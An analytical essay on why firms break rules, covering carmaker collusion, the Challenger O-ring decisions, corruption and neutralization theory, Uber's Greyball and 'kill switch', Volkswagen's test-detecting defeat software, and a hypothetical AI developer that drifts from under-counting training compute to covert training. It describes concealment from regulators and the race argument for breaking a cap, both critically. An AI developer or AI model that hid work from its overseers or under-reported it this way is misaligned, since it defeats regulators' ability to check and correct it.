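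A carmaker with a small tank attracts customers from rivals with large ones, so each company would rather be the only one to cheat. Alé-Chilet and colleagues show that a joint reduction in pollution control can be worthwhile only if it lowers the penalty that each company expects. For example, a carmaker that would gain €30 million in profit by cheating alone will obey if its expected penalty is €40 million. If all three cheat, each might gain only €20 million, but the agreement is worthwhile if the expected penalty drops to €10 million.

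A company's expected penalty could drop when its competitors cheat too. The public and the authorities may blame each company less when several are guilty, and an unusually small tank attracts less suspicion if competitors' tanks are just as small. A competitor that is cheating is also unlikely to report anyone. The effect on reporting could be large, since the researchers estimate that between a quarter and almost half of a lone cheat's extra profit would have come from business taken from competitors. National authorities may also hesitate to punish several big employers at once. In Germany, for example, the car industry employs 11 percent of manufacturing workers.

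Altogether, Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that acting jointly reduced the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million. The range is wide because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the agreement. In one version of the model, the whole industry would have complied. In another, the companies would have fallen short anyway, though by less, so the agreement may not have caused the breach.

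The carmakers' case needs a different remedy from the truck-engine case. A truck-engine maker that feared being undercut might have welcomed proof that its competitors were obeying the rule. The carmakers already knew what their competitors were doing, and that knowledge made their agreement work. Alé-Chilet and colleagues therefore see a role for competition authorities, which can add a penalty for the agreement itself.

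### Mixed evidence on scarcity and competition

These cases come from markets where cheating helps firms win or keep customers. Research on firms in general is less consistent. As Bennett and colleagues note, Staw and Szwajkowski argued in 1975 that scarcity pushes firms towards illegal acts, and found a correlation between the two in a broad sample of corporations. *Can Illegal Corporate Behavior Be Predicted?* (Baucus and Near, 1991) found that scarce resources made violations more likely, but that violations were most likely when resources were plentiful. Similarly, Mishina later found that unusually successful manufacturers offended more.

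Thin margins are therefore a poor general explanation. The evidence counts less against the other two pressures, because a highly profitable firm can still fear losing customers or believe that its rivals cheat. The studies also count convictions or official charges, which growing firms may face more often simply because they attract more attention from regulators and competitors.

Laboratory experiments can measure the effect of competition more cleanly. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to design an experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They ran 45 of the designs with more than 18,000 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, but the results differed between designs by more than chance would explain. A researcher who ran only one of the experiments could have found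 a clear harmful effect or none, depending on the design.

This is good evidence against the idea that competition always corrupts people. It is weaker evidence about truck engine makers, because participants in an online experiment compete for small sums and don't risk their company's survival. Most markets also differ from a laboratory contest in that customers and competitors can punish a cheat.

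Sometimes nobody gains when everyone cheats. Bennett and colleagues describe research on American liver-transplant centres, which competed for organs by exaggerating how ill their patients were. Because competing centres responded by exaggerating too, patients received organs in much the same way as if all the centres had been honest. But if only one centre had been honest, it would have harmed its own patients.

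### Rivals who report cheats

A firm that obeys the rule loses business to a competitor that doesn't, so it has a reason to expose that competitor. More competitors could then mean more people looking for violations, and competition would discourage cheating instead of encouraging it.

A regulator may fail to act on information from rivals, as the truck-engine case shows. Mercedes-Benz went to the EPA in 1991, and in 1993 John Deere told the agency that it had found software in truck engines that distinguished steady driving from other driving and raised emissions. The EPA took no action against the manufacturers until at least 1997. Companies waiting to see whether the rule would be enforced against everyone therefore had several years of evidence that it would not be.

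Reporting also depends on some competitor having obeyed the rules. The seven accused companies held 95 percent of the market, which left few honest competitors to report them. The German carmakers' agreement had the same effect by design, until Daimler eventually revealed it to the Commission and escaped a fine. Authorities can give even a guilty company a reason to report the others by offering immunity to the first member to confess.

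Finally, a rival has to be able to find the violation. Deere and Mercedes-Benz could because anyone can buy an engine and run it on a test bench. A competitor cannot check a chemical plant's discharge log this way, or how much compute an AI developer used in training, though it may hear about either from an employee who changes jobs.

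## Normalization of deviance: when a breach stops looking like one

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organization comes to treat departures from its own standards as acceptable. People who cheat to meet a target, or because a competitor cheats, usually know at first that they are breaking a rule. After years without a bad result, the same conduct can seem ordinary, and new employees may never learn that anyone once objected to it.

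Vaughan developed the concept in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan found that the managers at NASA had followed the agency's rules, so the concept is not a ready-made explanation of corporate lawbreaking.

### The damaged seals

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments to keep hot gas from escaping. Each joint had a second ring in case the first failed. The engineers had predicted no damage to the rings, but hot gas eroded them on some flights.

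To find out why NASA kept flying, Vaughan traced the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards, using an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch decision describes a cycle that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters repeated many times:

1. *Sign of danger.* Engineers inspect the boosters after a flight and find a damaged ring.
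2. *Acknowledgement.* The group officially records the damage as a possible danger.
3. *Review.* Engineers look for the cause, run tests and calculate how much damage the joint can tolerate.
4. *Acceptance.* The group officially declares the joint an "Acceptable Risk".
5. *Launch.* The shuttle flies again.

Each time, the group compared the new damage with what it had accepted before, instead of with the original design, which allowed none. If it had accepted 1 millimetre of erosion, for example, a ring with 1.3 millimetres would look only slightly worse, and once the group had accepted that, so would one with 1.7. The group could therefore accept 1.7 millimetres without ever approving a jump from 0. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls the first acceptance the critical decision because it became the precedent for the later ones.

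According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA also moved the joint from its "Criticality 1" list to a lower category for parts with a backup. In the month before the launch, NASA marked the problem as closed in its reporting system.

The warnings were much less clear at the time than they seem now. After a flight with damage, engineers usually found a particular cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and corrected it, and several flights without damage followed. In January 1985, after three very cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas eroded the first ring and reached the second. The engineers thought Florida was unlikely to get that cold again, so they did not hurry to collect temperature data. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. Even this reassured the engineers, because they had changed a procedure to position the rings better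 and had predicted that the change would make erosion more likely.

NASA later came to regard the foam that kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank as a maintenance problem, until a piece fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The board that investigated the accident found that NASA's decisions about the foam had followed the same course as its decisions about the O-rings. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports that Vaughan took part in the board's work, so the finding is not fully independent support for her account.

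Engineers can reasonably revise a standard when experience shows that an early limit was too cautious. NASA's mistake was to treat each safe return as evidence that the joint was safe without finding out why the damage kept happening.

### Production pressure and structural secrecy

NASA did not stop to find out partly because of production pressure. The agency had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that the programme would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites on many flights a year. Everybody who worked on the boosters knew that the schedule was important. Vaughan argues that this pressure affected what seemed reasonable to them, rather than making them knowingly trade safety for speed. As long as their figures supported flying, they could not justify halting flights for the long tests that might have explained the damage.

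Vaughan calls the other main obstacle structural secrecy. The structure of an organization keeps people from knowing what goes on in other parts of it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists use language that outsiders don't understand, summaries leave things out, and people receive more paperwork than they can read. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers depended on what each group told them. They questioned the booster group's analysis aggressively, but they couldn't challenge an assumption they didn't know about.

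Both mechanisms affected the discussion the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. They had rushed their charts to finish before expensive launch preparations began at midnight, and NASA managers found errors in the charts. The 34 participants were at three sites, connected only by telephone. Thiokol's staff left the line to confer, and its managers overruled the engineers. The engineers still objected, but people at the other sites did not know this. Nor did the engineers know that those people expected a cancellation. Investigators later found a clear relationship when they plotted temperature against damage for all the flights, which the engineers had the data to do but had not thought of.

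### Why NASA's mistake was not a deliberate violation

Vaughan chose the Challenger case because she believed it was a typical example of misconduct. The presidential commission that investigated the accident seemed to have found that managers hid safety problems from their superiors to keep to the schedule. But when Vaughan compared the managers' actions with NASA's written procedures, she found that the supposed violations were what the procedures required. Flying with eroded O-rings departed from the design, but NASA had a formal process for accepting such risks. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the agency had waived its requirements for the O-rings. Following every procedure also reassured people that they had done all they could for safety. Vaughan concluded that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct.

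The commission had been harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission thought that managers at Marshall and Thiokol either knew or should have known about the danger in the joints, and did not tell senior officials. The two views are partly compatible, because people who should have known about a danger may still not have known. Vaughan has the better evidence on what the managers believed. If they had thought the morning launch was unsafe, they could easily have reduced the risk by waiting for a second launch window that afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F, though this was still colder than the engineers wanted.

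If Vaughan is right, nobody at NASA committed a deliberate violation as defined earlier, because nobody knew or strongly suspected that a rule forbade the launch. Normalization of deviance therefore does not by itself explain why people break a rule they know applies to them.

Vaughan thinks the same process may also contribute to real misconduct. In the electrical equipment industry, price-fixing was so normal that even executives who knew it was illegal did not regard it as deviant. People can evidently stop feeling that something is wrong while still knowing it is against the law. Vaughan also suggests that many offenders may never have thought of their behaviour as wrong, but this is a conjecture that the Challenger case can't support because it involved no offenders.

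### How corruption becomes routine

The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand proposed an account in 2003 that does cover people who know what they are doing. As Jenkins and Delbridge (2017), in *Trusted to Deceive*, summarize it, three processes make corruption normal:

- *Institutionalization.* The corrupt practice becomes a routine that people carry out, often without thinking about whether it is proper.
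- *Rationalization.* The people involved develop explanations that make the practice legitimate in their own eyes.
- *Socialization.* Newcomers learn to carry out the practice and accept it.

In the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*, Anand gives an example that resembles Revco's false Medicaid claims. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, wrongly refused about 10 percent of a pharmacy company's claims and did not correct the errors. An official at the company decided to submit every tenth claim twice, reasoning that the company would receive only what it was owed. The practice continued long after the official had left. By then the data-entry clerk did not know why every tenth claim was submitted twice, and thought this was how to do the job.

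Of the two, only the official broke the rule deliberately. Normalization turned that decision into a habit, whereas at NASA nobody ever decided to break a rule. Investigators who question only the current staff may therefore wrongly conclude that a fraud began by accident.

Other newcomers do learn what they are taking part in. Experienced colleagues treat the practice as normal, attribute the newcomers' doubts to naivety, and praise them for being "aggressive" or "loyal" when they join in. If newcomers refuse, colleagues pressure them to take part, then insult or ostracize them until they leave. Ashforth and Anand argue that without such teaching, corruption would end when the people who started it left. They add that leaders who reward or ignore corruption often send employees a clear signal that it is acceptable, even if the leaders take no part themselves.

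Jenkins and Delbridge used this model to study a British firm whose receptionists answered calls for other businesses and pretended to be in those businesses' offices. They interviewed 48 receptionists, 30 of whom talked about lying as part of the job. The receptionists overcame their early discomfort, and many came to enjoy lying well. The study makes it more believable that ordinary employees can learn to deceive people every day, but it is weak evidence about crime because the lying was legal and the owners had built the business on it from the start.

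### From late orders to forged signatures

Darley (2005), in *The Cognitive and Social Psychology of Contagious Organizational Corruption*, describes a case in which small steps led to serious fraud. Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, a Massachusetts software company, wanted to report steadily rising sales. The chief executive first let salespeople count orders that arrived a few days after the quarter ended. Later they counted orders from far into the next quarter, and eventually they forged customers' signatures on orders they expected to receive.

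As at NASA, people judged each step against the last one. The company also had to keep increasing the false count, because every sale it counted early was missing from the next quarter. Suppose a company needs 100 sales a quarter but makes only 95 each time. If it counts 5 of the second quarter's sales early, that quarter has only 90 left, so the company has to take 10 from the third quarter and then 15 from the fourth. Darley suggests that the people who claimed the first few late orders did not foresee this.

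The court record gives less support to the idea that people at the company drifted into fraud without noticing. According to the First Circuit's *United States v. Bernard F. Bradstreet* (1998), the company's written policy did not allow staff to count a sale while major uncertainties remained. Management reminded the sales staff of this policy in June 1992, the month of the earliest false sales in the indictment. Employees hid side agreements from the auditors, sent products to a storage facility so that the books would show a shipment, and forged customers' replies when the auditors wrote to confirm sales. The judge told the jurors that an honest belief in the figures would be a defence, but they convicted Bradstreet, the company's president, of securities fraud.

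The court's summary does not describe the forgeries as growing out of milder practices, so the main evidence that they did is Darley's retelling of a magazine article. Even if Darley's account is right, a gradual progression can only explain how employees reached the point of forging letters, because people who write a customer's reply themselves cannot believe they are just interpreting the sales policy generously.

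### Barkett and colleagues on AI developers

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the organizations building AI are prone to the kind of drift that preceded earlier disasters. They identify four mechanisms:

- *Production pressure.* Competition makes safety checks look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger.
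- *False assurance from prior success.* People take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy.* Information about risks does not reach the people who could act on it.
- *Erosion of independent oversight.* Regulators come to trust and rely on the firms that they supervise.

They use Challenger to illustrate the first two. They illustrate structural secrecy with Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Its operators had become used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them. They illustrate the loss of oversight with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator.

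Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at AI developers. The companies race one another, and each release that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. Safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that products came before safety. Developers also write, apply and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them.

These observations are plausible, but the three disasters do little to show where they will lead. Barkett and colleagues chose the cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, which happens mainly after a disaster. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work and not how often they end in failure. Such cases also cannot show that the mechanisms make failure more likely. If nine in ten organizations that run dangerous technology are under production pressure, three picked at random would all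 be under pressure 73 percent of the time, so finding it before three disasters is hardly surprising. Vaughan describes the conditions behind structural secrecy as common to all organizations. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry it covered, from health care to rail. These findings make it more likely that AI developers normalize some risks too, but they don't help predict which organizations will have a disaster.

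They also concede that the behavior they see at AI developers might be organizational learning under difficult conditions. They propose testing this by tracking changes to the companies' safety policies. If the companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety findings, but if they are normalizing risk, the changes should follow competitive events such as a rival's release. Nobody appears to have run this test on a large set of policies yet. The test also couldn't distinguish normalization from deliberate risk-taking, since a company that loosens its policy the week after a rival's release may fully understand the risk.

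Barkett and colleagues say that normalization works through following rules, not breaking them. Their argument is therefore a reason to expect AI developers to approve dangerous training runs through their normal procedures, which is a serious risk, but it isn't a reason to expect them to hide runs from a regulator.

### A developer that miscounts its compute

Drift could still bring a developer closer to a deliberate violation. Imagine a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed. It trains three models in a row, and each time it leaves something more out of the total that it reports:

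| Model | What the developer leaves out | Reported total (10^24 FLOP) | Full total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Operations repeated after hardware faults | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Second | Also the experiments that prepared the main run | 0.98 | 1.15 |
| Third | Also part of the main run itself | 0.98 | 1.40 |

With the first model, the developer counts in its own favour. If the law does not mention repeated operations, the developer's lawyers sincerely think these need not be counted, and the report to the regulator explains the method, then this is a contested reading of the law, which the regulator can reject.

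With the second model, somebody argues that the experiments, like the repeated operations, are not part of the finished model. If the law is unclear about experiments and the developer openly reports leaving them out, this is still a contested reading of the law. But the staff may have seen guidance under which experiments count, or they may avoid asking the regulator because they expect to be told that experiments count. In either case, they at least strongly suspect that they are over the cap, so the violation is deliberate.

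There is no such doubt about the third model. Its main run alone exceeds the cap, and somebody knows this before the run starts, because engineers can estimate its size. Reporting 0.98 is therefore a lie, and the run is covert training.

Drift therefore becomes a decision at the second step, when somebody suspects that the experiments count but leaves them out anyway. Outsiders can rarely tell what somebody suspected, but they can check whether the developer still explains its method. A false explanation is much stronger evidence of a decision than a missing one, which may be an oversight. The side agreements that Kurzweil's staff kept from the auditors were similarly strong evidence.

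Normalization would make the third step easier. Staff who compare the third model with the second would see an increase of 22 percent, although the third run is 40 percent over the cap. Colleagues who accepted the earlier omissions may find it awkward to object now. But the developer would still need a separate reason to want the larger model, such as a deadline or a rival's progress.

A training cap also leaves less room for drift than NASA's O-ring standard did. NASA's booster group decided for itself how much erosion was acceptable, whereas a developer cannot change a legal cap. Only the method of counting can drift, and a regulator could limit this by publishing detailed counting rules and checking every report against them instead of against the developer's previous report.

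Inspections could also end drift, though sometimes by turning it into a deliberate violation. Darley describes engineers at Goodrich, an American manufacturer, who were developing an aircraft brake that was too small to work. When the customer's engineers came to see it, the Goodrich staff hid the problem, and Darley suggests that this was how many of them became part of the fraud. If an inspector asked our developer about its experiments after the second model, its staff would similarly have to either admit the omission or conceal it and knowingly commit themselves to the violation.

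## Reasons that make lawbreaking feel justified

People who know they are breaking a rule, and have not grown used to doing so, may still feel entitled to break it. A neutralization is a justification that lets them break the rule without seeing themselves as wrongdoers. The idea comes from *Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957), a sociology article on juvenile delinquents.

Sykes and Matza argued that delinquents mostly accept society's rules but claim too many exceptions. They disagreed with some sociologists of the time who thought delinquents lived by an opposite moral code, because many delinquents felt guilty when caught, admired honest people and refused to steal from friends. The criminal law itself recognizes exceptions such as self-defence, and delinquents add more that no court would accept. This explanation seems to fit managers at least as well as teenagers, since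 few managers reject the law in general.

### Five techniques of neutralization

Sykes and Matza described five techniques. Several of the business examples below come from *Denying the guilty mind* (Benson, 1985), which is based on interviews with convicted white-collar offenders.

- *Denial of responsibility.* Offenders blame forces beyond their control. Wells Fargo employees who had cheated often blamed the pressure to sell.
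- *Denial of injury.* Offenders say that nobody was really hurt. Building contractors told Benson that they sometimes asked a competitor for a price so that they could submit a bid they didn't want to win. One called this a "technical violation" that kept the firm's name in front of a customer.
- *Denial of the victim.* Offenders say that the victim deserved it, or the victim is so distant that they hardly think of one. The pharmacy official who submitted every tenth Medicare claim twice reasoned that Medicare owed the company the money.
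- *Condemnation of the condemners.* Offenders attack the people who accuse them. The contractors said that prosecutors only wanted to win a big case for the sake of their careers.
- *Appeal to higher loyalties.* Offenders say that they did it for others. An employer convicted of a tax offence told Benson that nearly all the hidden cash had gone to trusted employees, to save them tax.

The contractors also said that bid rigging was an everyday practice that predated their firms and was necessary for survival. Benson compares them to a basketball player who fouls an opponent to stop a certain basket. The player breaks a rule to win, and trying to win is an essential part of playing. Business people may likewise feel that staying in business matters more than the laws on how to do it, and that they are doing what society expects of them.

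### Whether the justification comes before the act

Sykes and Matza claimed that people often adopt these justifications before they offend, and that this makes the offence possible. They admitted that the research was "scattered and fragmentary". If people make up the justification afterwards, it may ease their conscience but can't have caused the offence.

Benson's interviews can't show whether offenders made their excuses before the offence or only afterwards, because they had already been through a prosecution in which their intent was the main issue. Their excuses also varied with what was plausible for the offence. Contractors and tax offenders mostly admitted the conduct but denied any criminal intent. Of ten people convicted of fraud or false statements, seven said they were innocent, and they typically blamed associates. Fraud is hard to commit by accident, so they had few other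 excuses. Embezzlers admitted that they had knowingly done wrong and pointed to unusual troubles in their lives. This pattern suggests that people look for the best available defence once they need one, though some may also avoid offences that they could not excuse to themselves.

Court records have the same weakness. *The Making of a Mismarker* finds neutralizations in the case of Kareem Serageldin, a banker jailed after the financial crash, partly by comparing his account with the regulator's complaint. But much of his account comes from his plea and sentencing hearings, where any defendant has a reason to make the crime sound less serious.

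Some indirect evidence suggests that moral beliefs influence people before they offend. In the vignette experiments, participants who thought an act seriously wrong were unwilling to commit it whatever they stood to gain, so a belief that makes the act seem less wrong could remove an important restraint. To show that this happens in firms, researchers would have to record what managers believe and then track who later offends. The next best evidence is messages written before a decision. Without either kind of evidence, a neutralization is a plausible contributing cause, but an offender's own account is poor proof of it.

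### Three pictures of the violating firm

Neutralization explains how people break a rule they accept. Other firms think the rule itself is wrong, and some never understood it. The political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described both kinds of firm in 1984, based on interviews with American regulators and businesses. They also described a third kind, the amoral calculator, which Vaughan credits to them.

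| Picture of the firm | Why it breaks the rule | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | Breaking the rule pays | Inspect and punish |
| Political citizen | It thinks the rule is unreasonable | Negotiate, and change the rule if the firm is right |
| Incompetent organization | It misunderstands the rule or manages its staff badly | Teach and advise |

A regulator that chooses the wrong response can make things worse. Suppose the chemical plant's managers refuse to build the treatment unit because a cheaper filter would remove as much solvent. If the regulator fines them without listening, they may conclude that it cares more about obedience than about the river, and contest every later order. If the managers are instead calculating, an offer to negotiate lets them pollute cheaply for several more months. And if the staff don't know how to run the equipment, they won't learn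 how from a fine or a negotiation.

A calculating firm can pretend to have principles. Its managers may even convince themselves, after breaking a rule for money, that the rule was bad anyway, which would be a neutralization. An objection is more likely to be sincere if the firm raised it openly before anyone caught the violation, because a firm that wants a rule changed has to tell somebody what is wrong with it. Hiding the violation does nothing to change the rule, but it doesn't prove that the objection is insincere, because a firm may reject a rule and still fear the penalty.

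### Breaking a rule in order to change it

Some companies go into a business with changing the law as a major part of their plan. Barry and Pollman (2016) call this regulatory entrepreneurship, in a paper of the same name. It doesn't have to involve breaking the law. For example, Tesla wanted to sell its electric cars directly to customers, which many American states prohibited, so it lobbied and went to court to change this.

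Other companies start operating under a very favourable reading of the law, or ignore it, and try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can react. When regulators do act, the companies ask their customers to protest. Yishan Wong, a Silicon Valley investor whom Barry and Pollman quote, reasoned that a company such as Airbnb could establish itself worldwide before governments had finished debating and enforcing new rules. Wong also thought that the company's officers would risk little personally for minor violations, even if lawsuits destroyed the company. This is similar to weighing the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty, except that success can also remove the penalty.

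The ride-hailing company Uber used this strategy in many cities where taxis needed special licences. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop, Uber hired lobbyists and sent its customers the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds of customers wrote angry emails. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers, and several weeks later Uber had a temporary permit.

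The strategy can do some good. Barry and Pollman note that many laws protect a small, well-organized industry at a small cost to each member of the public, so a company with a popular service has more reason to fight them than anyone else outside the industry. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) also identifies opportunities for democratic feedback in such conduct. But a company will campaign for the rules that suit it, whether or not they suit the public, and this kind of feedback works only if officials can see what the company is doing.

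### How Uber's open defiance became concealment

Uber openly began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits in December 2014, and the city promptly ordered it to stop and sued it. On 5 December, a city employee outside a concert hall booked four Uber rides, but the driver cancelled each time.

Uber used a software tool called Greyball, which identified officials from data in the app and kept them from getting rides. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber tagged 17 accounts in Portland, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in two weeks. The report says that Uber's general counsel had approved the tool. Uber left Portland on 21 December, then returned with a permit the following April and removed the tags.

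The bureau found no sign of evasion after that. Its officers could inspect drivers waiting at the airport without using the app, and the results were much the same as for drivers they had booked through it. The bureau acknowledged that this did not prove the companies had never used such tools again. After the New York Times revealed Greyball in March 2017, Uber said it would stop using it against regulators. Fortune (2017) reported that the Department of Justice had opened a criminal investigation.

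Leaked records described by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, show that Uber used a "kill switch" during police raids in at least six countries to cut its office computers off from its servers. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, ordered its use as police arrived at the Amsterdam office, and during a raid in Paris an Uber lawyer emailed colleagues asking them to "kill access now". A spokeswoman for Kalanick said the switch protected trade secrets and customers' privacy without deleting data, and that Uber's lawyers had approved it.

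Barry and Pollman say that outsiders can rarely tell whether such a company is breaking the law deliberately, since it can usually claim that the law is unclear. But the records show that at least one senior person at Uber did not think the law was unclear. During official efforts to shut Uber down in Thailand and India, its head of global communications told a colleague, in stronger language, that the company was just illegal.

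Uber therefore combined open defiance with concealment. It had to be visible to customers, because their support protected it politically, but inspectors who could book rides could collect evidence against it. Deceiving only the inspectors gave it time to become popular. An AI developer could not defend an illegal training run in quite the same way, because a model still in training has no users to protest on the developer's behalf. The developer would have customers on its side only after releasing the model, which is a reason to hide the run until then.

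### The argument that a worse actor will get there first

Uber could say that it was giving people cheaper rides. An AI developer that wanted to exceed a training cap could say that it was protecting the world from a less careful rival, or from a hostile country. In Sykes and Matza's terms this is an appeal to a higher loyalty, and it is much grander than the ones that Benson heard. Written out, the argument has five steps:

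1. If this developer stays under the cap, somebody else will soon build the more powerful system anyway.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a large influence on how safely things go.
3. This developer would be more careful than the one that would otherwise be first.
4. Exceeding the cap would put this developer first, without making its rivals more dangerous.
5. The benefit outweighs the harm of breaking the law, including the damage to the cap itself.

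Developers have publicly used parts of this argument for other purposes. In March 2025, OpenAI told the American government that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on data freely while American companies lost the right to use copyrighted works. The next month, it revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei of Anthropic argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if companies in all democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

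None of these statements is a recommendation to break a law. But they show that the justification existed before there was any cap to break, so it could not be merely an excuse invented after a violation. It may still be partly an excuse for racing, which developers were already doing.

The argument has some merit, but its strength depends a good deal on the numbers. Suppose a developer thinks the new system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer built it, and a 20 percent chance if its rival did. The developer also thinks that if it obeys the cap, the rival is 60 percent likely to go ahead, so the risk is 0.6 × 20, or 12 percent. Breaking the cap would seem to reduce the risk to 10 percent. But if the rival is only 40 percent likely to go ahead, the risk from obeying is 8 percent, and breaking the cap makes things worse.

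The result also depends on how risky the developer believes its own system is. If the system is really 15 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, obeying is safer unless the rival is more than 75 percent likely to go ahead. Developers have an obvious motive to underestimate the risk from their own systems. If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. A company that deceives the regulator also loses outside checks on its work and gives everyone else a reason to doubt that it is careful.

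The claim that somebody else will build the system anyway is strongest when the cap doesn't bind the rival, for example because a foreign government has refused to join. It is much weaker when the cap covers everyone and inspectors can check compliance. The claim can also be self-fulfilling. As in the payoff table for two firms, each developer may cheat only because it expects the other to, and a secret run that leaks would confirm the other's fears. The rival might then build its own system too, adding to the risk from the first developer's system instead of replacing it.

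Even if all five steps hold, they don't show that the developer should act in secret. It could report the rival, ask for better inspections or openly challenge the cap in court. When OpenAI changed its framework, it said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment to its safeguards. A developer that chose secrecy would also have to believe that the authorities would stop its run but could not stop the rival's.

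The same fear of rivals is a reason to want binding rules. A developer that wants to slow down but expects to lose its place if it does so alone should welcome a law that slows everyone. Ten months after arguing that others would carry on, Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block training runs inside companies, including his own. Such proposals are some evidence that developers mean what they say about the race, though developers risk little by making them while no law is close to passing. A developer that sincerely asked for a cap could still break it later if it came to believe that a rival was secretly breaking it.

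## Volkswagen's diesel software: testing the explanations on one case

So far, the evidence for each explanation has come mostly from a different case, such as DuPont for calculation and Wells Fargo for targets. It is easy to find a case that suits a theory, so trying all the explanations on the same case is a fairer test. Volkswagen is a good choice because its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice contains a long statement of facts that the company accepted as true.

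Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with defeat devices in the United States from model year 2009 to 2016, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

### The choice in 2006

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a new diesel engine for American passenger cars, in a project it called US'07. Selling diesels in America was an important strategic goal, but much stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides would take full effect in model year 2007. According to the statement of facts, managers in the engine development department realized that they could not design a diesel that met the new limits and also attracted enough American customers.

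Their staff designed software instead. Regulators test a car on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software recognized the pattern, the car ran in a mode that met the nitrogen oxide limit. On the road it ran in another mode and sometimes emitted 35 times the limit. The engineering company IAV helped design and test the software, and later agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty, as the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* reports.

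Volkswagen's engineers took the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. On 17 May 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's software, which he called the "acoustic function", served only to beat the test and could "absolutely not be used for US'07". That autumn, lower-level engineers, with their supervisors' support, objected to the device and took the matter to the head of the department. In November, after employees explained what the software was for, the head decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

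A new head took over in May 2007 and led another heated meeting that October. This manager also let the project continue, knowing that the cars could pass the test only with the software. In November the manager sent colleagues photographs taken with California's governor at an event promoting the cars as "green diesel".

### From broken parts to false answers

In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in the clean mode on the road, which overstressed the exhaust system. In July they explained this to two managers, one responsible for engine development and the other for product safety. Both managers told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to show how the software worked.

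The engineers then changed the software so that cars started in the dirty mode and switched to the clean one only when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they had the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, since it stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Some employees objected to this addition and asked their superiors to decide. The head of engine development approved it in April 2013. Volkswagen later installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and told the customers that it was an improvement.

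Outsiders exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and the California Air Resources Board, working with the EPA, began asking the company increasingly specific questions.

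Managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees told the Californian regulator that driving patterns and technical issues explained the difference between test and road emissions. The company also offered repairs. When the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models, managers approved a script for a meeting on 19 August 2015 that still concealed the software. An employee disobeyed instructions there and revealed that some cars treated their exhaust differently during roller tests. Volkswagen admitted using the software on 3 September.

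Even then the concealment continued. Audi had put a defeat device in its own larger engine. When the EPA alleged this on 2 November, Volkswagen denied it, but Audi admitted it to the EPA 17 days later. About 40 employees of the two companies had also deleted thousands of documents, and several of them had taken an in-house lawyer's remarks as advice to do so. Volkswagen later recovered many of the documents.

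The secret lasted almost nine years after the November 2006 meeting, even though many people knew it and engineers had objected to the software at least three times. Their objections apparently went to their superiors and not to a regulator.

### What the documents leave out

The statement of facts is better evidence than an offender's excuses, because Volkswagen admitted things in it that harmed the company. But lawyers negotiated it to support criminal charges of conspiracy, false statements and obstruction. Those charges required proof of what people knew and whom they deceived, so the document covers this in detail and includes little about the pressure people were under or how they justified themselves. For example, it mentions no threat to dismiss an engineer, but this is only weak evidence that nobody made one.

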